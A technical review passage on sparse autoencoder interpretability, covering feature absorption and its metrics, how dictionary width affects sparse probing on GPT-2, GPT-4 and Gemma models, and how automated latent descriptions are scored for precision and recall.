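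In further experiments, absorption was often partial. In one, the strength of A varied slightly around 1. When both features had strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22, which matches the formula with unit-length directions for $\delta \approx 0.78$. The specific latent adds a fixed amount of A for each unit of B, so the general latent fires weakly to supply the rest. When A dropped to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. In another experiment, B appeared without A in 5% of its occurrences. Absorption still occurred but was much weaker: the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of only about a third.

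Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features, where there was no L1 penalty at all.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder could help detect absorption. In the artificial example, the specific latent's encoder reads only B while its decoder writes a mixture, and the cosine between them is 0.71. The mismatch would be hard to see in a real SAE. If the only difference were a letter component of 0.12 in the decoder, the cosine would still be about 0.99.

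### Why width matters

A specific latent must exist before it can absorb anything. An SAE with no latent for "short" has to represent the word with more general latents, including the one for S. The S latent therefore has no gap there, though it may have the opposite fault, hedging. In a wider SAE, "short" gets its own latent because that lowers the error on the rest of the word's content. Once that latent exists, adding the S feature to its direction barely increases the loss.

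Each new word latent can create another gap in a general latent. Suppose a wider SAE gains latents for ten S words, each present in 1% of inputs, while S words as a whole make up 25%. If all ten absorb the "starts with S" feature, the S latent's recall falls to 60%. Reconstruction and sparsity both improve, so the drop does not show up in the training loss.

As a sparse autoencoder gets wider, common words are likely to get latents before rarer ones. A gap at a rare word has little effect on ordinary text, but researchers measure absorption by counting each token in a model's vocabulary once, so that gap counts as much as one at a common word. Measured absorption can therefore keep growing at widths where its effect on ordinary text has become small. Dead latents limit this growth because they cannot absorb anything.

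### Two ways to measure absorption

Both common metrics use the first-letter task, because the correct answer is known for every token. They differ in how they decide that another latent has taken over. Chanin and colleagues use ablation:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the single latent that classifies the letter best, and add the next best as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
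3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would change the model's score for the correct letter.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.
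6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Step 2 excludes ordinary splitting from the count. For example, in one SAE on layer 0, adding a second latent for L raised F1 by about 0.08 because one latent covered capitals and the other covered lowercase letters. Later latents added less than 0.01 each.

The result is a conservative estimate because it leaves out cases where the main latent still fires weakly and cases where several latents share the letter. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the position where it will write its answer, and after that, changes at the word's position no longer affect the answer. The thresholds are judgement calls, though Chanin and colleagues say that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 in step 5 would work as well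 as 1.0.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with a projection, so the metric works at every layer. They had found SAEs in which most cases of absorption were partial or involved several latents. Let $a_i$ be the strength of latent $i$ on a token, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe's direction, both of length 1. Then $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ is the amount of the letter that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The procedure starts with the same probes and the same rule for choosing main latents. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, it then does the following:

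1. Add up the contributions of the main latents, and call the total $M$.
2. Compare $M$ with the amount of the letter in the model's own activation. If $M$ is at least as large, the token scores 0.
3. Otherwise, add up the positive contributions of all other latents, and call this total $O$.
4. Give the token the score

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{O}{O + M}.$$

The SAE's result is the average over all these tokens, including those that scored 0. For example, an activation might contain 10 units of the letter, with the main latents supplying 2 and other latents supplying 6. The score is then $6/8 = 0.75$. The ablation metric would give this token 0, because a main latent still fires.

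The definition also limits how similar an absorbing latent must be to the probe, how much it must contribute and how many such latents may count. The benchmark's settings leave all three limits inactive, so every active latent with a positive contribution counts, however small. Suppose the main latents supply 9.5 of the 10 units, one other latent adds 1 and another subtracts 0.5. The score is about 0.10, although the main latents supply nearly all of the total. Part of the score may come from accidental overlap between directions. Such overlap should not by itself create a trend with width, because only active latents contribute, and at a fixed L0 a wider SAE has no more active latents.

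SAEBench plots one minus the absorption score so that higher is better on all its charts. A curve that falls with width therefore means absorption is rising. Values from the two metrics are not comparable, because one is a share of tokens and the other is a fraction averaged over tokens.

### What happens as SAEs get wider

Chanin and colleagues applied their metric to the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16k and 65k latents on layers 0 to 17. Absorption rates were higher in the 65k SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, but showed no clear pattern across layers. The team also found absorption in every other SAE it tested, including its own L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and its TopK SAEs for the Llama model.

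Karvonen and colleagues, using the projection metric, also found that absorption increases with width. Between 4k and 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B, it grew for all seven designs, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested training addresses absorption. In the Gemma Scope width series, it kept growing up to 1M latents on both the 2B and 9B models. Both teams published these results as plots without tabulated values, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

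Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give more detailed counts in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, which covers 18 TopK and 18 ReLU SAEs on the first-letter task with a Gemma model. They call a latent absorbing if it represents a letter in place of the main latents on at least three test tokens. They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the SAEs, an average of about 9 per letter in each SAE. A TopK SAE with 65k latents and an L0 of 40 had about 79 per letter. That SAE is sparse as well as wide, so width does not explain the whole difference.

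Absorption also seems to be spread across more latents in wider SAEs. In a TopK SAE with 4k latents and the same L0, one latent accounted for 306 of the 486 absorbed S tokens. In the 65k SAE, it typically took 26 latents to account for half of a letter's absorbed tokens. This compares one letter with a typical figure, but it fits the account above, in which a wider SAE has many more word latents that can each absorb a small share.

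First-letter classification shows how absorption affects a latent's usefulness. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder was most similar to the probe and measured its precision, recall and F1. No SAE matched the probe. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, as one would expect from absorption, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 differed by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values.

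Latents from the 16k SAEs had higher F1 than those from the 65k SAEs. The team also tested editing on layers 0 to 9 by setting the latent for a word's true letter to zero and switching on the latent for a randomly chosen letter. These edits changed the model's answer more successfully with the 16k SAEs, and the best results came at an L0 between 75 and 150. Even in the best SAEs, the answer switched completely for some words and hardly changed for others. Absorption would produce this mixture, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive removes nothing.

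### Misses that absorption does not explain

Low recall is not always due to absorption. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest latent that covered most of the letter's tokens and looked at the tokens it missed. Across all their SAEs, another latent had absorbed only 19% of the missed tokens. In TopK SAEs with 16k or 65k latents and an L0 of at most 80, the share was between 50% and 71%.

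Many of the other misses were non-English words. The probe correctly classified 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber" that the B latent missed, and absorption accounted for one of these misses. For a similar group of Indonesian verbs beginning with M, it accounted for 6 of 243. The researchers conclude that the model itself represents the first letter of these words weakly. Some ReLU SAEs with a low L0 had no latent for a given letter, so they missed many tokens without any absorption.

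A researcher who only counts missed tokens can therefore misjudge how much absorption an SAE has. Across the SAEs, the absorption rate had a correlation of 0.15 with the overall miss rate, but 0.95 with the rate of misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired.

They also examined why the general latent in TopK SAEs doesn't fire when a more specific one does. A TopK latent can have a positive value and still not fire because others are larger. At $k = 20$, the general latent's value was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. At $k$ of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cut-off. In the artificial examples, the general latent's encoder subtracts the specific feature until nothing is left. In the TopK SAEs, some signal for the general concept remained, but too many other latents were stronger.

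### Whether the specific concept belongs to the general one

The usual explanation of absorption assumes a hierarchy, in which every case of the specific concept is also a case of the general one. Zhang and colleagues dispute this for first letters. They found that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired only on tokens where its letter latent also fired. This follows partly from the definition, since an absorbing latent must fire on tokens where the letter latent does not. Their stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter.

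Their main example, the latent that absorbed 306 S tokens, fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% start with S. The others contain "st" elsewhere, such as "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent seems to detect the letter sequence "st". The letter latents are also inexact. In 55% of the cases they examined, the latent that best covered a letter fired on nearly all tokens starting with that letter, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers describe its concept as "the letter near the start". On a token such as "stasis", both concepts apply, and the SAE uses the more specific one.

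These numbers fit poorly with the simple argument that absorption lowers the training loss. A latent that adds the S direction wherever it fires makes an error on every token that doesn't start with S. In the artificial data, exceptions in 5% of cases made absorption much weaker, so a latent with exceptions in 44% of cases should hardly absorb at all. The count may exaggerate the mismatch, because it treats all tokens in the vocabulary alike, while common ones appear far more often in training. Some of the exceptions, such as "estanding", have an S near the start, and the model may represent that S too.

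The dispute is about what the gaps mean. If the SAE has learned "S near the start" and "st", the first latent's failure to fire on an "st" word is an error only relative to the label a person gave that latent. Its recall is still low for someone who wants to find all S words. But under this interpretation, the absorption rate measures how far an SAE's concepts differ from a list of human ones, so a different list could give a different rate at the same width.

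### Hierarchies other than spelling

First letters are an unusual test because every word has exactly one, and it has little to do with the word's meaning. In 2026, researchers looked for similar problems in other hierarchies, but they did not compare autoencoders of different widths.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested lists of related words, such as weekdays and months. These lists had their own latents, which often fired where the latent for the broader group, such as "time", did not. This happened for 60% of list-group pairs, compared with 13% when the researchers replaced the list with a random subset of the group. The result suggests that general latents have gaps for meanings as well as spellings. It does not establish absorption, because the researchers did not test whether the weekday latents contain the direction for "time".

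A different group, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A typical family is "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". Their theory predicts when an SAE should represent several members of a family by one shared direction. Each member has the family direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ members are present at once, a latent for each costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity and leaves no error, where $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent. A single family latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family latent is cheaper when

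$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In the outcome the paper calls absorption, the general latent replaces the specific ones, which is almost the reverse of what happened to "short". The specific latents in the calculation already contain the family direction, a state that Chanin and colleagues call absorbed. When only one member is present, as when a token is a single word, $k-1$ is zero and the family latent never has an advantage, so the formula does not predict gaps in first-letter latents.

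The team tested the theory on TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M by comparing how well decoder directions matched a family's shared direction and its members' own directions. On held-out families, the results followed the predicted order, with a partial correlation of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Groups of unrelated words did not show the pattern. However, the researchers chose a different measure for each layer after their preregistered test turned out to depend mainly on family size. The correlation also uses only decoder directions. In a separate test, the researchers passed the combined activations of one to four family members through the SAE's encoder, and activation in the family direction rose with the number of members. Adding the family direction to Pythia's own activations at layer 6 raised the model's score for the family's name, but adding a member's direction had the same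 typical effect. These results suggest that SAEs reflect families of meaning, but they do not show whether a "fruit" latent fails to activate on apples.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, studied SAEs trained on image representations. They linked a general latent to a specific one, such as "tennis" to "tennis racket", if the general one usually fired whenever the specific one did. In a standard TopK SAE, the general latent was often weaker than the specific one, and its strength hardly followed that of its specific latents.

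They call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, in which the general latent does not fire. It resembles the partial absorption in the artificial experiments, where the general latent fired at only 0.22. The pattern was similar for three image encoders, which suggests that it comes from how SAEs are trained and not from one model's representations. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but still showed soft absorption. The method probably understates hard absorption, since it would never have linked a general latent to a specific concept if the latent failed to fire on most cases of that concept.

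## Sparse probing: whether a single latent matches a known concept

Sparse probing is similar to the first-letter task but covers concepts beyond spelling, such as the language of a text, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. A researcher runs labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, then trains a small classifier on only one or a few latents. If the classifier is accurate, the SAE has a latent that roughly matches the concept.

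The natural baseline is an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, this probe can weight all 2,304 dimensions freely to fit the labels, while a sparse probe can only use directions that the SAE learned without labels. The performance gap between the two probes indicates how much of a concept is present in the activation but missing from any single latent.

OpenAI and SAEBench both ran versions of this test, but their procedures differ in ways that affect how the results change as width grows.

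### Two procedures

Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some concern the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a text or a person's occupation, and others come from science quizzes and collections of moral judgements. For each task they fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent, with one weight $w$ and one bias $b$, and kept the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\Big].$$

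Here $y$ is 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if not, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0 if the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 1. On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, predicting 0.5 every time gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Here $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK step sets most latents to zero. This value is a linear function of the activation vector, so the procedure in effect tries every encoder direction as a linear classifier and keeps the best one. A latent can be selected even if it rarely fires on the examples.

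In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks are to identify professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub files, and topics in news articles. The procedure for each task is as follows:

1. Cut each text to 128 tokens, run it through the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens. Each text then has one number per latent.
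2. On 4,000 training texts, compute each latent's average for texts with the concept and for texts without it. Keep the 1, 2 or 5 latents with the largest difference.
3. Fit a logistic probe to those latents.
4. Report its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

The team focuses on the single-latent result because a one-to-one match between latents and concepts is easiest for a person to interpret. They select latents by mean difference because it is fast and an earlier study of neurons found that it works about as well as more elaborate methods.

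The rule can still pick the wrong latent. Suppose one latent fires at strength 20 on 10% of the positive texts, a second fires at 1.5 on 95% of them, and neither fires on the other texts. Their mean differences are 2.0 and about 1.4, so the rule picks the first, which is 55% accurate on a balanced task, although the second would have reached 97.5%. The latent for "short" is an example of such a strong, narrow latent. If these latents become more common as the dictionary grows, SAEBench's rule will understate how well a wide SAE matches general concepts. Gao and colleagues' search avoids this problem because it tries every latent.

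### Why width can help or hurt

A wider dictionary gives the probe more latents to choose from, and one of them may represent a concept that no latent in a narrower dictionary did. But feature splitting can also divide the concept among several latents, none of which covers it alone.

Suppose a concept is present in half of the test examples and a wide SAE splits it evenly over four latents. Each latent is perfectly precise, but even the best one covers only a quarter of the positive examples. Its recall is 0.25, and its F1 score is

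$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4.$$

A probe that uses all four latents classifies every example correctly. With $m$ equal pieces, the F1 score of one piece is $2/(m+1)$, and the other scores fall in a similar way:

| Latents that share the concept | Recall of one latent | F1 | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
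| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The loss column assumes that the probe uses only whether the latent fires. Gao and colleagues' probe also uses values below the cut-off, so it may do better on the missed examples. It could also compensate for some of the gaps that absorption causes, since the displaced general latents in Zhang and colleagues' TopK SAEs usually kept a positive value at a $k$ of 20.

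Widening an SAE can first improve and then worsen how well a single latent matches the same concept. Suppose the task is to tell Python files from an equal number of files in other programming languages. A narrow SAE might have one latent for source code in general, which fires on every file and gives 50% accuracy. A wider SAE might have a latent for Python and reach 100%. A still wider one might split the Python files evenly among four latents, each of which gives only 62.5%. If the tasks in a benchmark peak at different widths, their average accuracy can be nearly flat across widths even though width matters a great deal for each task.

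The score also depends on how a concept splits. SAEBench averages activations over a whole text, which can hide splitting between tokens. Suppose each token of a French text activates one of four French latents at random. In a text of 100 tokens, the chance that a particular latent never fires is $0.75^{100}$, or practically zero. Any of the four would identify French texts almost perfectly, even though each covers only a quarter of the tokens. Splitting lowers the score when different texts activate different latents, for example when one latent fires on legal French and another on conversational French. So a flat curve on SAEBench's test does not rule out heavy splitting between tokens.

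### Results in GPT-2 and GPT-4

In the OpenAI grid for GPT-2 small, probe loss generally improved as the number of latents grew. As $k$ increased, it first improved and then got worse, and it was poor at $k = 512$, where other trends in the grid also stop holding. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single entries of the activation vector.

The team also tested SAEs with 128 thousand, 1 million and 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAEs did better than single entries of GPT-4's activation vector, which gave a probing loss of 0.600. Their scores kept improving during training, although the training loss doesn't use the concept labels. The SAE with 16 million latents began to develop useful latents for these tasks only after about 10 billion tokens, which is more than most published SAEs are trained on. Wide SAEs may therefore look worse than narrow ones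 on this test because their training stopped too early.

The improvement with width is partly expected, because a wider SAE gives the search more latents to choose from. If a wider SAE contained all the encoder directions of the narrower one, the lowest probe loss could only stay the same or fall. Real SAEs are not nested in this way, but a search over 131,072 directions still has more chances to find a low loss than a search over 2,048, including by luck. If the same 1,000 examples were used to fit and score the probes, the best of 131,072 independent, useless latents would beat guessing by roughly 0.010, and the best of 2,048 by roughly 0.006. Luck could therefore account for a small improvement but is unlikely to explain a large one.

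Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on the same layer of GPT-2 small and did not find a general improvement with width. They used eight datasets and the same eight SAEs as in their stitching experiments. With a probe on the single best latent, the relationship between width and accuracy was "complex and dataset dependent". They also plotted accuracy for a probe on the top 50 latents, which should include most of the pieces of a split concept.

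Several differences could explain why the two GPT-2 results disagree. Leask and colleagues measured accuracy, which changes only when an example crosses the classifier's threshold. The OpenAI team measured cross-entropy, which also improves when the classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and they trained every SAE on 300 million tokens, which is about 390,000 per latent at the narrowest width and 3,000 at the widest. The OpenAI team trained to convergence. The OpenAI team also averaged over 61 tasks, and an average can improve even if results on many tasks get worse. Leask and colleagues plotted each of their eight datasets separately, which would show such declines.

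### Results in Gemma, and the effect of layer

In SAEBench's main suite, sparse probing scores varied little across SAE widths, designs and sparsity levels. Every SAE did much better than a probe on the best single entry of the activation vector, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The number of latents in the probe had a clearer effect. Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAEs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and the SAEs' advantage grew substantially when the probe used five latents instead of one. This fits the idea that one latent often covers only part of a concept, but it doesn't show that greater width causes concepts to be split.

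The benchmark's first release, in December 2024, gave more definite results. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the effect of width on sparse probing differed greatly between layers 5 and 19 of the model's 26. Wider SAEs were strictly worse in early layers, while results were mixed in later layers. The best L0 for probing also differed between layers. The team suggested that the pattern might reflect how the model processes text, since later layers tend to have more abstract features.

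An early layer mostly represents the current word and its neighbours, so extra latents there are likely to go to particular words and spellings. A concept such as "about a nurse" would then be split across many word latents. In a later layer, the model may already have combined these words into one feature, and a wider SAE has a better chance of giving that feature its own latent. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 32, simple token patterns described latents best in early layers, while later layers gave better probe scores. They compared layers at only one width, so the results support only part of the explanation.

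The December result needs some caution, because the team warned in the full benchmark, published in March 2025, that new evaluations had changed some of their earlier findings. For example, the first release had suggested that ReLU SAEs suffer less from absorption, but after the team improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers concluded that dead latents had caused the earlier result. The new suite covers only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so it cannot be used to repeat the comparison between layers.

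The March paper includes the Gemma Scope width series. Its summary of those results lists some measures that improve with width and others that degrade. Sparse probing is in neither group, and the summary reports only that its scores increase at later layers. This agrees with the December finding that the layer matters, and it suggests that any trend with width is weaker than the difference between layers.

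Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of tasks, 113 yes-or-no datasets, for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about halfway through the model, where ordinary probes worked best. They picked latents by mean difference, as SAEBench does, but used only the activation at the last token of each text. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

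Averaged over all datasets, width was "relatively unimportant". A higher L0 and more latents in the probe both helped. The authors therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0 at widths of 16k, 131k and 1M for the rest of their work, with 16 or 128 latents per probe. A probe with that many latents can recombine a split concept, so its insensitivity to width is less surprising than it would be for a single latent. All their Gemma SAEs come from one middle layer, where the December results also suggest there would be no clear trend.

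### How much the noise allows

Gao and colleagues call their probe-based metric "quite noisy" and say that more and better tasks would improve it. Karvonen and colleagues quote the remark to explain why their own scores fall in a narrow range. Only part of the noise would shrink with more test data.

With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for one task is about 1.3 percentage points. Averaging accuracy over 35 independent tasks reduces it to about 0.2 points, so test set size is not the main problem.

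The choice of tasks matters more. Suppose widening an SAE typically changes accuracy by 5 points, up on some tasks and down on others. If the 35 tasks were independent, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. But they come from only five datasets, and tasks from the same dataset may well respond to width in the same way. In the extreme case, there are only five independent results and the standard error is about 2.2 points. An average gain or loss of 2 points would then be weak evidence about concepts outside the benchmark. The 5-point figure is only an illustration, but Leask and colleagues' curves do differ between datasets.

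Many latents change with the random seed, so retraining an SAE at the same width could change a single-latent probe's result on some tasks. When a comparison uses only one SAE for each combination of width and sparsity, this variation looks the same as an effect of width.

The tasks may also be too easy to separate good dictionaries from better ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16k latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy of the model with random weights. An ordinary probe on the full activation vector was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for the random one, whose activations still carry information about which words are in the text. That information is evidently enough for most answers. SAEs on the random model did about as well as single entries of its activation vector, or worse, while SAEs on the trained model did much better. Sparse probing can therefore detect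 whether an SAE has learned meaningful directions, but it is less suited to measuring the much smaller differences between widths.

The improvement that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 is probably real for their procedure and layer, since it appears across a large grid of SAEs. The decline in Gemma's early layers is plausible and has a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it comes from a first release that the team later revised. Neither result shows that wider SAEs are generally better or worse at matching human concepts.

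### Comparison with ordinary probes

A good score on one latent is more impressive if it approaches that of an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improves results. Their baselines were logistic regression and four other methods, including nearest-neighbour classification and small neural networks, all trained on the model's activations. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUC on test data, first choosing from the baselines alone and then with SAE probes included.

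With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score, because a method that looks best on validation data can do worse on new data. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, where a dictionary of meaningful concepts might keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. They tried as few as 2 training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and training sets with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

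SAE probes also often generalised worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the team changed the language of the test texts. The eight latents with the largest mean difference, from an SAE with 131k latents, included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. The team had a language model rank the eight by relevance, using their written descriptions. On this task and one of two others, a probe with only the top-ranked latent did better on the changed texts, by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUC. For the third task, they concluded that the concept needed all eight. Using more latents can recover a split concept, but it can also bring in latents that correlate with the label only in the training data.

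These results are more informative about the practical value of SAEs than about width. An ordinary probe learns its direction from the concept's labels, while an SAE's directions are fixed before anyone names the concept, so it would be surprising if a few SAE directions regularly beat the probe. The probe's performance is a useful upper reference point for measuring how well a dictionary matches human concepts.

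Better SAE designs may narrow the gap. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, propose an SAE that applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same direction to detect each latent and to reconstruct from it. They trained versions with 16k and 32k latents on Gemma-2-2B and report that these beat both existing SAEs and dense activations on SAEBench's probing tasks. They argue that improved SAEs now overcome Kantamneni and colleagues' objections. But on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark, the new SAEs' gains were marginal. The claims also concern probes limited to a few features, and the dense reference uses the entries of the activation vector directly, so it seems closer to SAEBench's 0.65 baseline than to a full linear probe.

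Even an untrained dictionary can do fairly well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares a trained SAE for Gemma 3-4B with a dictionary read from the model's unembedding matrix, which has one direction for each output token. On four datasets, covering news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and professions, the untrained dictionary achieved 92% to 100% of the SAE's accuracy above chance. If the SAE scored 80% on a balanced task, 92% would mean a score of 77.6%. With 50 features per probe, the two were equal. Particular words reveal the answer in many of these tasks, so a direction for a word can substitute for a direction for the concept. Such tasks leave little room for a wider SAE to score higher, even if it has learned concepts that the narrower one lacks.

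One experiment on artificial data is more favourable to probing, which was a better guide to the quality of the latents than reconstruction was. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes tests on data whose true features are known, with five training runs for each L0. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best probing scores and also matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the data poorly. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which chooses latents one after another, reconstructed best but did badly on both other measures. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, so the experiment does not cover what happens when a dictionary is wide enough to split them.

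## Automated interpretability: precision and recall of latent descriptions

In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers then measure how well the description predicts when the latent fires on other texts. This needs no labels, so it can cover any latent that fires often enough to supply examples. Sparse probing covers only concepts that someone has labelled, because it starts from a concept and looks for a latent that matches it.

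Automated interpretability scores mostly rise with width, even in SAEs where absorption leaves more gaps in the general latents. The usual tests compare a description with texts that activate the latent and with random texts. Few texts in either group are ones where the latent should have fired but did not.

### Writing and scoring a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this. It first records when each latent fires over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, it then gives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama writes a description, such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". Finally, a language model acting as judge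 uses the description to predict how the latent behaves on further excerpts. The judge's task can take several forms:

- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Bills and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2.
- Detection: the judge reads a whole excerpt and answers whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
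- Fuzzing: the judge reads an excerpt in which some tokens are marked and answers whether the marks are in the right places.

Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also had people rate how well the descriptions of 81 latents fitted particular excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For example, a description that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

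A latent can have a clear role and still score low. One latent in an SAE with 131k latents for Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was 0.6, because the texts that come before such words share no simple pattern.

### Why precision and recall need separate measurement

A description that is too broad loses precision because it predicts firing where the latent doesn't fire, and one that is too narrow loses recall because it misses some of the latent's firings. Recall here is the share of the latent's firings that the description predicts, whereas in the first-letter task it was the share of a concept's cases on which the latent fires. A latent can therefore miss many cases of a concept even if its description has perfect recall.

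Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every instance of "stop" still gets a high score. Suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 instances of "stop", and 100 of them follow "don't" or "can't". The description "the word stop" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Simulation scoring usually tests a description on the texts that activate the latent most strongly, plus some random texts. Few random texts contain "stop", so the 900 false predictions hardly affect the score.

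Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. A narrow SAE might have only a general latent for "stop", which the broad description fits. A wider SAE might have a latent for "don't stop", and the same description would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a latent's strongest examples with descriptions written from examples of all strengths. They tested each description on 100 excerpts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its strength range, and on 100 that did not. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and excluded unrelated text well, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from all strengths covered more activations but were sometimes too broad. Testing only on the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

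### Neuron to Graph: descriptions made of token patterns

Measuring precision properly is expensive, because a judge has to read many texts on which the latent might not fire. Gao and colleagues therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a cheaper method by Foote and colleagues. N2G describes a latent by a collection of short token patterns, some with wildcards:

1. Take up to 16 random tokens on which the latent fires, each with the text before it.
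2. Shorten each text from the left to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining position with a padding token, a filler without content. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Insert a padding token at the beginning, to check whether the latent depends on the position in the text.

For the "don't stop" latent, the shortest ending would be "don't stop". Replacing "don't" with padding would keep the latent from firing, so that position would not become a wildcard and the pattern would not match every "stop". But if the latent also fires on "won't stop" and none of the 16 examples contains that phrase, the patterns will miss it.

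Recall is the share of 16 other firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so their predictions were almost always right but they missed nearly half of the firings. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05, so the patterns were useless for predicting when it fires.

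In GPT-2 small, latents were generally easier to describe with N2G as $n$ grew and as $k$ fell. The exception was the SAE with $n = 2{,}048$ and $k = 512$, whose latents were trivially easy to describe because they fire so often. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so a pattern that matches every token has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4. In an SAE with $n = 131{,}072$ and $k = 32$, the average latent fires on about one token in 4,000, and the same pattern has an F1 score of almost zero. N2G's precision and recall measure only whether a latent fires, so such a pattern gets credit even if it doesn't predict when the latent fires strongly.

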